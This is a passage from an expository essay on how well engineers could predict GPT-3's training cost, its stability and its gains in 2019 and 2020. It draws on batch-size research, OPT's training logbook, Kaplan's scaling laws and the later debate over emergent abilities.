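To test this, McCandlish and colleagues trained models at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and recorded how many updates and examples each run needed. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose critical sizes ranged from tens of examples to millions. The largest, over 8 million game frames, was for OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. Harder tasks generally had larger critical batches, so the researchers suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful models might be easy to spread over many machines.

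"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" (2018) tested only one-layer LSTMs for language, trained on the One Billion Word benchmark. The critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns, grew from about 700 tokens early in training to about 100,000. LSTMs of three sizes had roughly the same gradient noise scale, a measure used to predict the critical batch size, when they had the same loss. The larger ones reached a lower loss and so ended with a larger noise scale. This gave some reason to expect that a much larger model could use much larger batches, but in 2018 it meant extrapolating a long way, from small LSTMs to large transformers. Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements to transformers in January 2020.

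OpenAI measured the noise scale while training GPT-3 and used a batch of 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each copy of the model took 128 GPUs, 10,000 GPUs would hold 78 copies, and each copy would get 20 sequences per update, which would keep an eight-stage pipeline busy 74% of the time. A batch of 100,000 tokens has only 49 sequences, so 29 of the copies would be idle.

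### How long GPT-3 would take

Training GPT-3 took 3.14×10²³ operations. At the 29.5 teraflop/s per GPU that NVIDIA had measured, one V100 would need about 123,000 days. The table shows how long each of two clusters would take, assuming that the speed per GPU stays the same as the cluster grows.

| Speed per V100 | Where engineers measured it | 1,024 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teraflop/s | 40 billion parameters, layers split across servers | 710 days | 73 days |
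| 29.5 teraflop/s | Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs | 120 days | 12 days |
| 38 teraflop/s | ZeRO, 8 to 100 billion parameters on 400 GPUs | 93 days | 10 days |

Published speeds often count recomputed operations as useful work. If these speeds do, the training times would be about a third longer. The middle row comes to 3 million GPU-hours, so each dollar per GPU-hour would add $3 million to the cost of the run.

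Engineers could have made this calculation in the autumn of 2019, and the answer depended mostly on having a large enough cluster. OpenAI had one. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built the company a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 processor cores and a 400-gigabit-per-second connection for each GPU server, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). Brown and colleagues probably used this machine, but they write only that they used V100s on part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, and they did not publish how many GPUs they used or for how long.

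### A trillion parameters in memory

Rajbhandari and colleagues also considered a model with a trillion parameters. It would need 16 terabytes of memory. All three stages of ZeRO together would split this into 15.6 gigabytes on each of 1,024 GPUs, which would fit on hardware that already existed.

*ZeRO: Memory Optimizations Toward Training Trillion Parameter Models* argued that AI clusters of the time lacked the compute to train a trillion-parameter model in a reasonable time. NVIDIA had trained BERT-Large, with 330 million parameters, in 67 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters, about 3,000 times as many, would take 140 days on the same hardware if it needed no more text than BERT-Large, and it would probably need more. The paper concluded that such a model would require an exaflop machine, one capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second. By the same reasoning, it expected a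 model with 80 to 100 billion parameters to take a few weeks on 1,024 GPUs.

Both estimates were too low for a model trained on as much text as GPT-3. Training a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens requires 1.8×10²⁴ operations, which would take 1,024 V100s almost two years at NVIDIA's measured speed. But the shortage of compute soon ended. If the GPUs in Microsoft's new supercomputer were V100s, it had a theoretical peak of about 1.3 exaflop/s and could have trained the model in about ten weeks.

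### Stability and hardware failures

Before GPT-3, engineers had trained a 17-billion-parameter model, Turing-NLG, from start to finish and had run models of up to 100 billion parameters for long enough to time them. They could calculate the memory, communication and running time for 175 billion parameters, but not whether the loss would keep falling smoothly for about 94,000 updates or how often the machines would break down. GPT-3 would take about 20 times the compute of Turing-NLG, so problems that had been too rare to notice could become routine. Because of these two unknowns, nobody knew how much work would have to be repeated, so the final cost was uncertain too.

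The best evidence on both came later, from Meta. In *OPT* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues describe training OPT-175B, a model meant to match GPT-3, on 992 of NVIDIA's newer A100 GPUs in late 2021. Meta also published the 114-page logbook its engineers kept during training, partly to show how much human work the run required.

In two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, or almost two restarts a day. For a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They replaced more than 100 servers.

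The loss also diverged repeatedly, shooting up instead of falling. When it did, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule was partly improvised. They found two warning signs. The activations of the last layer suddenly grew, and the loss scale, a factor by which the software multiplies the loss so that small gradients don't vanish in 16-bit arithmetic, fell to zero around the time of a divergence. They tightened the limit on the size of gradients, which helped early in training. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they went back to Adam.

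Some of this trouble may have been avoidable. Zhang and colleagues mostly copied GPT-3's settings to reduce the risk of instability, but they planned a peak learning rate of 1.2×10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's and higher than the rate for their own 66-billion-parameter model. Larger models usually need lower rates. The team did catch one problem in advance through small runs, and left out parts of its training text that had caused gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A talk about OPT at Meta's @Scale conference covered the limits of small runs as a guide, along with numerical instabilities that can appear midway through training.

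Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculated how much time the run lost to these problems. The run took 4.30×10²³ operations, or about 33 days of work at the reported speed of 147 teraflop/s per GPU. It lasted 56 to 63 days, so the cluster was productive for only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because 147 teraflop/s was the team's best speed, not the average. The number of operations is about a third higher than 6ND gives for 300 billion tokens, the increase expected from recomputing activations.

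Someone planning GPT-3 in 2020 with these figures would have reserved 10,000 V100s for about a month instead of 12 days. That would have more than doubled the bill, but a company prepared to pay for GPT-3 could probably still have afforded it.

Failure rates also turned out to vary a lot between clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. That is about 0.5 a day per 1,000 GPUs, less than a third of OPT's rate. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes an openly developed model with 176 billion parameters, reports only one or two GPU failures a week on a cluster less than half the size of OPT's. A planner in 2020 could have learned a cluster's failure rate only by running it for a while.

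Breakdowns waste time, but training can continue if checkpoints are frequent and restarts are quick. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that saving checkpoints in GPU memory would allow training on more than a million GPUs. Handling breakdowns still takes work, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for users of its supercomputers, still covers critical batch size, failures and automatic restarts.

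Instability was a greater risk for OpenAI than hardware failure, because engineers can replace a faulty server but may have no known way to fix a loss that keeps diverging. OPT and BLOOM show that later teams could train models of this size, but those teams knew from GPT-3 that it was possible and could start from its published settings. The two models are also a biased sample, since developers rarely publish the runs they abandon.

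## The January 2020 scaling laws

Engineers could calculate how much memory and time a hundred-billion-parameter model would need, but those calculations gave no reason to expect that it would perform better than a smaller one. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published formulas for a transformer's loss as a function of its size, training data and compute. They also derived a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data, and found that two of their laws contradict each other at large scale.

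### The experiments

The team trained its models on WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data with links posted up to October 2018. The dataset held 96 gigabytes of text, or 22.9 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of those tokens for testing. The models processed the text in passages of 1,024 tokens.

Model size ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For a standard transformer, this count is about 12 × layers × width², where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. One layer of width 8 gives 768. A model that small needs about 400,000 more parameters for its vocabulary, so including them would have hidden the trend among small models. In GPT-2, which has 48 layers of width 1,600, the vocabulary and position parameters add less than 6%.

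A standard run took 250,000 updates with a batch of about half a million tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the training text. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 updates and then decayed to zero. The team tried other schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice of schedule mostly didn't matter, as long as the schedule included a warmup and a final decay.

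To isolate the effect of data, Kaplan and his colleagues trained one model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2, the smallest of which had 22 million tokens, and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. To measure the effect of compute, they reused the learning curves from their existing runs and found which model had the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

### Three power laws

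Each of the three laws describes the loss when only one resource is scarce:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C_{\min})=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C_{\min}}\right)^{0.050}$$

The large constants are the values at which the loss would be 1 nat. They depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

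| Scarce resource | Range measured | Ten times as much multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to cut the loss by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Six orders of magnitude | 0.84 | 4.0× |
| Tokens | Three orders of magnitude | 0.80 | 3.0× |
| Compute | Eight orders of magnitude | 0.89 | 8.2× |

The parameter law gives 2.74 nats per token for a model with 150 million parameters and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion.

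$C_{\min}$ is an estimate of the compute each run would have needed with very small batches. The team made this correction because nearly all the runs used the same batch size, which was too large for some stages of training and too small for others. To estimate $C_{\min}$, they measured the critical batch size for transformers and found that it depends on the loss but not directly on model size. The critical batch size doubles with every 13% fall in the loss and reached one to two million tokens for their largest models. Training at that batch size takes twice as much compute as $C_{\min}$. The correction lowered the compute exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

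### Shape, other text and LSTMs

At a fixed number of parameters, the shape of the network had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. This made planning much easier, because a developer could choose the shape that ran best on the available machines. But even a 3% difference in loss is significant in terms of model size, since the parameter law implies that lowering loss by 3% through added parameters alone would take about one and a half times as many.

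Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Loss was somewhat higher on these texts than on WebText2, but it fell with model size at almost the same rate. A model's loss on WebText2 predicted its loss on the other texts, regardless of its depth or training time. The gains therefore extended beyond pages that Reddit users liked, although the tests covered only ordinary written text.

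The LSTMs in the study predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind further in, while transformers kept using the earlier text. This helps explain why Baidu's curves for recurrent networks were an unreliable guide to transformers. The team also tried transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers. These did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than standard transformers given the same compute.

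### Size and data together

When both parameters and data are limited, the loss follows

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for parameters and data, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are the matching constants. With unlimited data this reduces to the parameter law, and with an unlimited model to the data law. Rosenfeld and colleagues had included a constant for the loss that no model can remove, but this formula has none.

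The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 updates. It implies that the data needed to avoid overfitting grows more slowly than model size, as N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data. Baidu's earlier results with LSTMs had implied that data should grow faster than model size, as about N^1.4. Kaplan and colleagues noted the difference but didn't explain it.

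They put the amount needed to train a model almost to its lowest loss at

$$D \gtrsim 5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}.$$

For a model with one billion parameters, this is 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it is about a trillion tokens. But a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given amount of compute should train on fewer tokens than this.

### Dividing a compute budget

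Large models learned more from each token than small ones and reached any given loss in fewer updates. To work out how far to exploit this, the team fitted a formula to the learning curves:

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

S is the number of updates, adjusted to what training with very large batches would take, and $S_c$ is about 2,100. The term with N is the loss a model of size N would reach if it trained forever. The term with S is the extra loss from stopping early.

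If the compute and batch size are fixed, a model that is 1% larger gets 1% fewer updates. The extra parameters reduce the size term by 0.077% of its value, and the lost updates increase the early-stopping term by 0.76% of its value. At the best model size these changes cancel, so the early-stopping term is about a tenth of the size term. The best use of the compute is therefore to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level where it would settle.

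This proportion is the same for every budget, so cutting the loss by 10% means cutting both terms by 10%. That takes 0.9^(−1/0.077), or 3.9 times the parameters, but only 0.9^(−1/0.76), or 1.15 times the updates. The critical batch size also grows by a factor of 1.65 as the loss falls. Together, the three factors multiply the compute by about 7.5. Most of the increase goes into parameters because the size term shrinks slowly as parameters are added.

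In terms of exponents, a 3.9-fold increase in parameters for 7.5 times the compute means that N grows as C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues give 0.71 for this calculation, and 0.73 when they read the best sizes directly off the learning curves. They adopted the measured value:

$$N_{\text{opt}}\approx1.3\times10^{9}\;C_{\min}^{0.73}\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\approx2\times10^{10}\;C_{\min}^{0.27}$$

with $C_{\min}$ in PF-days. The table applies their fitted constants to a tenfold increase in the budget.

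| | $C_{\min}$ = 1 PF-day | $C_{\min}$ = 10 PF-days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.4× |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 37 billion | 1.9× |
| Batch size (tokens) | 2.0 million | 3.5 million | 1.7× |
| Updates | 10,800 | 11,600 | 1.07× |
| Tokens per parameter | 15 | 5.3 | |
| Predicted loss | 2.66 | 2.37 | |

The number of updates hardly changes as compute grows, so a developer with enough machines could spend ten times the compute in about the same number of steps. This suited the methods for splitting work over thousands of GPUs. The usual practice was to train until the loss was within about 2% of its final level. The rule reached the same loss with 65% less compute, using 2.7 times the parameters and a seventh to an eighth of the updates. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

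For a run with GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days at the critical batch size, the formulas give an optimal size of about 310 billion parameters, trained on about 150 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter. GPT-3 was a little over half that size. By the same formulas, a model of GPT-3's size would need only about 23% more compute than the optimal model to reach the same loss, so the exact size seemed to matter little. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens was wrong.

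### A contradiction between two laws

The data law sets a lower limit on the loss that any model can reach with D tokens. If a developer follows the allocation rule, data grows only as C^0.27, so this limit falls as C^−0.026. The compute law predicts that the loss will fall as C^−0.050, nearly twice as steeply, so at some budget the predicted loss must drop below the limit. The table shows this with the published constants.

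| $C_{\min}$ (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss predicted by the compute law | Lowest loss under the data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Even rounding matters, since another version of the data formula in their paper, with an exponent of 0.26, moves the crossing to about 10⁵ PF-days.

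At least one of the trends had to fail at or before this point. The team also conjectured, more boldly, that a model would by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. At their 1.4 tokens per word, this is 2.4 nats per word, close to the 2.48 that the Baidu researchers had set as a target based on published estimates.

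The agreement is interesting, but it is weak support. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, whether or not the crossing has anything to do with language. Where these two cross also depends on how slowly the data grows. If data grew as the square root of compute, the limit would fall as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law predicts, and the crossing would move far beyond any compute budget expected at the time.

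Later in 2020, a largely overlapping team at OpenAI returned to the problem in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They found similar laws for images, video and mathematics problems, and the same kind of contradiction for images. They suggested that models learn more efficiently as they grow, until a single pass through the text teaches them nearly everything they can learn from it. Enlarging the model further would then help little, and the loss would fall only as fast as the data law allows.

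A blog post, *the scaling inconsistency*, compared this to mining a quarry. Better machinery gets the stone out faster, but once nearly all the stone is out, getting more requires a bigger quarry. The post assumed that little more good text was available, and so concluded that scaling on text alone would probably not be productive much beyond GPT-3. Henighan and colleagues were less definite. Even with GPT-3's results, they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of language.

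### How far the laws could be trusted

The evidence was strong within the measured range. A power law fitted the results much better than a logarithm, and the loss showed no sign of levelling off at the largest sizes. The exponent between NVIDIA's two smallest Megatron models was 0.077, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.076. It was lower between the larger Megatron models, which had fewer tokens per parameter.

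GPT-3 was an extrapolation from the study in both parameters and compute. It has 117 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and training it took about 270 times as much compute as a standard run of that model, which takes about 14 PF-days.

A rough calculation shows how much could go wrong over that distance. The parameter law gives 3.27 nats for 15 million parameters and 2.30 for 1.5 billion. Extending the curve through these two points by another factor of 100, to 150 billion, gives a loss that depends on the assumed floor:

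| Assumed floor (nats) | Loss at 150 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 |
| 1.0 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.87 |

All three are well below 2.30. Scaling up would have gained little only if the floor were close to 2.30, and in that case the curve should already have been flattening at 1.5 billion parameters. It was therefore reasonable to expect a model a hundred times larger to have a clearly lower loss, provided it had enough data and training went smoothly.

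The size of the gain was much less certain. The batch-size correction alone makes a large difference when the trend is extrapolated this far. For a run of 3,640 PF-days, the uncorrected compute trend predicts a loss of 1.61 nats, and the corrected one about 1.8.

The laws gave much weaker grounds for going beyond GPT-3. The crossing point was only about three orders of magnitude beyond a standard run of Kaplan and colleagues' largest model, though they described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came within a factor of ten of it in both parameters and compute. Given the uncertainty they stated, which they had no theory to reduce, the trend could have failed before GPT-3 finished training.

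### Why scaling laws hold

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the properties of a gas without describing its individual molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained the scaling laws, as the behavior of molecules explains the gas law. Researchers have since proposed several such theories.

Most theories start from the data. Text contains a few very common patterns and a huge number of rare ones, and a model that learns the common ones first has less to gain from each later one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for this in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on an individual token in their test text typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, then flattened again. These drops came early for many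 tokens and later for progressively fewer, roughly following a power law, and adding them up reproduced the smooth overall curve. This helps show how loss can be predictable even when a model learns individual things abruptly.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and calculated an exponent for data without fitting it to the loss curve. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β. In a small dataset, sampling noise hides the weak correlations between distant tokens, so a model can use only nearby context. With D tokens, the usable distance grows as D^(1/2β). A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^−γ. Putting these together, the part of the loss above the floor should fall as

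$$D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.141. For simple stories, the predicted exponent was 0.185. Both predictions were consistent with the loss of models they trained. However, the tests used small datasets, in which models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and the theory covers only the effect of data.

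Other results show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network. The loss followed a power law, although neither the network nor the walks did. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, found a possible cause in softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When one next token is much more likely than the rest, training has to push the scores far apart. The gradients shrink as the scores separate, so the loss falls only as a power law of training time, with an exponent of 1/3, largely regardless of the data.

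Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this with two other errors, one inversely proportional to the network's width and the other to its depth. Together these give an exponent of 1/3 for parameters as well, and they offer an explanation for the weak effect of shape. In the models used for the Chinchilla study, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the part of the loss above the floor by less than 5%.

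Much of the difference between an exponent of 1/3 and the 0.076 that OpenAI measured for parameters comes from the loss floor. The newer theories describe only the loss above the floor, whereas OpenAI fitted the whole loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that adding a floor to the fit for one family of models nearly doubled the exponent and cut the fitting error by almost a factor of ten. OpenAI's exponents are therefore better understood as slopes over the range it measured than as universal constants.

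Theories still differ on whether data or architecture sets the exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right, with the statistics of language dominating early in training and softmax later. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), Enoch and Dohmatob derived exact laws for a model that predicts each word from only the one before it. They wrote that first-principles explanations remain limited even in such simple settings. Liu and colleagues list when the laws will break down as an open question.

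## Whether lower loss was known to bring useful abilities

At the end of their paper, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to investigate whether continued improvement in loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". Their measurements could not settle this, because they had scored their models only on predicting text. They suggested that smooth curves might hide abrupt changes, just as an economy's total output grows smoothly without showing which new technologies lie behind the growth. Of the five claims behind the scaling bet, the claim that lower loss brings useful abilities was the least tested when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

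### What the average hides

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them are easy or have nothing to do with any particular skill. After "the United States of", even a weak model predicts "America". Suppose that one token in every 2,000 is the single-digit answer to a sum. A model that can't add gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so its loss on these tokens is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats. A model that can add gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats. If nothing else changes, learning to add lowers the average loss by

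$$\frac{2.30-0.11}{2{,}000}\approx 0.001 \text{ nats per token.}$$

Adding about 0.6% more parameters to a model with 1.5 billion would reduce the loss by the same amount, according to OpenAI's parameter law. Someone watching only the loss would therefore miss that the model had gone from guessing to getting nine sums in ten right. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.12 nats, a hundred times as much, but in principle that could all come from slightly better predictions of names, punctuation and stock phrases.

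On the other hand, a small drop in loss can matter more than it seems to. Kaplan and colleagues noted that if part of the loss is unavoidable noise, the distance to that floor is the more meaningful measure. They roughly estimated the floor at 1.7 nats. A model at 2.30 nats would then be 0.60 above it, and one doubling would remove a fifth of that gap, though the drop in loss wouldn't show what the model had learned.

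Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's chance of giving the right answer depends only on its loss on that answer. Developers track the average loss over all documents, which can fall while the loss on the answer stays high, especially if the training text contains little that resembles the question.

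### Meena's conversations

The best direct evidence of a link came from Google's chatbot Meena in January 2020. Adiwardana and colleagues measured the perplexity of several versions on conversations the models had not seen, then had people rate the replies in two tests. In the fixed test, each version replied to the same 1,477 snippets of conversation, and five crowd workers judged each reply. In the free test, crowd workers held 100 conversations with each version, on any topic and at least 14 turns long.

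The judges rated replies for being specific as well as for making sense, because dull replies usually make sense. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" scored 70% for making sense and 0% for being specific. The chatbot DialoGPT scored 62% for making sense.

Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in the average of the two ratings in the free test and 94% in the fixed one. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that automatic measures such as BLEU agreed poorly with people's judgements. The ratings varied little when the team repeated the tests seven times on the best version, with a standard deviation of 2 points in the fixed test and 1 point in the free one. That version scored 72%. The team thought that a model with lower perplexity might reach the human score of 86%, but said it was unclear whether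 the trend would continue.

The main weakness of this result as evidence for the scaling bet is that the test text and the task were nearly the same. Google measured perplexity on conversation, where replying sensibly is close to predicting what a person would say next. OpenAI, by contrast, needed lower loss on web pages to improve translation, question answering and much else. The ratings also didn't measure usefulness. In one sample, Meena explained its love of the ocean by saying it had moved to Hawaii to study marine biology, which is sensible and specific but untrue.

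### Task scores before GPT-3

The published figures for NVIDIA's Megatron models and Microsoft's Turing-NLG allow a small test of whether loss predicts a task score. Between the two largest Megatron models, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose at a rate of 29 percentage points for each nat that loss on WikiText-103 fell. Turing-NLG's loss was 0.057 nats lower than the largest Megatron model's, so extending the straight line predicts an accuracy of 68.2%. Microsoft measured 68.0%. The match is impressive, but the extrapolation is very short, and the slope was steeper, at 40 points per nat, between the two smaller Megatron models. LAMBADA is also a word-prediction task, so its scores should follow loss more closely than scores on most other tasks.

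The clearest evidence for tasks further from word prediction came from fine-tuning. *BERT* (2018), which introduced Google's model for filling in missing words, compares six versions of the model. The table shows how accurately they judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a film review is favourable (SST-2).

| Layers | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
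|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.84 | 1.76 | 77.9% | 79.8% | 88.4% |
| 6, fewer attention heads | 5.24 | 1.66 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| 6 | 4.68 | 1.54 | 81.9% | 84.8% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 3.99 | 1.38 | 84.4% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| 12, wider | 3.54 | 1.26 | 85.7% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 24 | 3.23 | 1.17 | 86.6% | 87.8% | 93.7% |

Every score rose each time the loss fell, even on MRPC, which has only 3,600 labelled examples. Earlier results had been mixed. One team had doubled the number of layers in its model without a consistent benefit, and another had found no gain from widening its model beyond a certain point. Google's researchers suspected that these teams had benefited less because they used their models as fixed sources of features instead of fine-tuning them. If so, the BERT results supported the bet on GPT-3 less than they appear to, since OpenAI planned to test GPT-3 without changing its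 parameters. BERT also differed from OpenAI's models in reading the text on both sides of a gap. When Google trained a version that read only from left to right, the score on questions about a passage dropped from 87.9 to 77.8.

Small reductions in loss also didn't reliably raise task scores. *RoBERTa* (2019), a study of how to train BERT better, reports results for the 12-layer model with three batch sizes. Going from the smallest batch to the largest lowered perplexity from 3.99 to 3.77. By the trend in the table, that should have added about 0.6 points on MNLI, but the score fell from 84.7% to 84.6%. A miss of that size could be chance, but chance doesn't explain why T5's translation scores had hardly moved over a 50-fold increase in model size.

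OpenAI's own zero-shot scores had risen as GPT-1 trained and as GPT-2 grew, but most were still too low to be useful.

### Tasks where size had not helped

In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) reported zero-shot results for all sizes of GPT-2 and several other models on six tests of common sense. Each model's answer was the option that gave the text the lowest loss. On questions about using everyday objects, the best model scored 63%, compared with 50% for always picking the more frequent option and 95% for people. On general common-sense questions, the best model scored 37%, compared with 21% for always picking the most frequent option and 89% for people.

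The best model did only slightly better than guessing on WinoGrande, a large collection of puzzles in which the model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The largest GPT-2 scored 54.8%, while always picking the more frequent option scored 50.4% and people scored 94%. OpenAI had reported a record 70.7% for GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a much smaller set of similar puzzles. WinoGrande had been filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from giveaways in the wording, so part of GPT-2's higher score on the older test may have come from such giveaways. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, the best plain model scored 53%, below the 55% for always picking the more frequent option. That model was a compressed copy of GPT-2, so the larger models had done no better.

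These results did not prove that the tasks were out of reach. A fine-tuned T5 scored 84.6% on WinoGrande, but it was larger than GPT-2 and also trained on labelled puzzles, so it is unclear which difference helped. Zero-shot scores also depended on how researchers posed the questions. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020) reports 68.9% on the everyday-objects test for a GPT-2 model, while Shwartz and colleagues got 63% with one twice its size. The two teams probably worded or scored the questions differently, and this mattered more than doubling the model's size.

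No trend was available for few-shot learning, the ability that GPT-3 became known for. OpenAI knew that transformers make good use of text from much earlier in a passage, and it had put example pairs in GPT-2's translation prompts. But its published results did not show how the benefit of such examples changed with model size, and its scaling laws did not predict this.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

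Brown and colleagues soon found an example of what Kaplan and colleagues had suspected. GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic jumped between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability just by extending the scores of small models.

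Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
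|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers scored addition digit by digit, the improvement looked gradual and predictable, whereas exact answers seem to appear suddenly. Other scientists did not think this fully ruled out emergence. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives an S-shaped curve, similar to the one for exact answers, for programs that always choose the model's most likely token.

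This argument is more helpful to people forecasting a model's abilities than to people using the model. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, so the model becomes useful suddenly even if its underlying skill improves gradually. Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the idea that emergent abilities disappear, and cites tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps persist.

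Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, found jumps that survived a change of measure. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks at many points during training. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then rose. The exam results had the same shape when the team measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers. They also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and all of them were still close to guessing on the same four tasks. Someone who had only those 28 models would have seen no sign of the improvement to come. (The 2.2 nats can't be compared with OpenAI's losses, because the text and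 the vocabulary were different.)

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in training and a group that mostly could not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but a graph with one model per size could show either a smooth rise or a sudden jump. The split remained when the team scored the models by loss. The team also partly reset a language model with 500 million parameters and retrained 80 copies on text that included exam questions. These copies split in a similar way, whereas copies of a model three times larger reliably learned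 the format of the questions.

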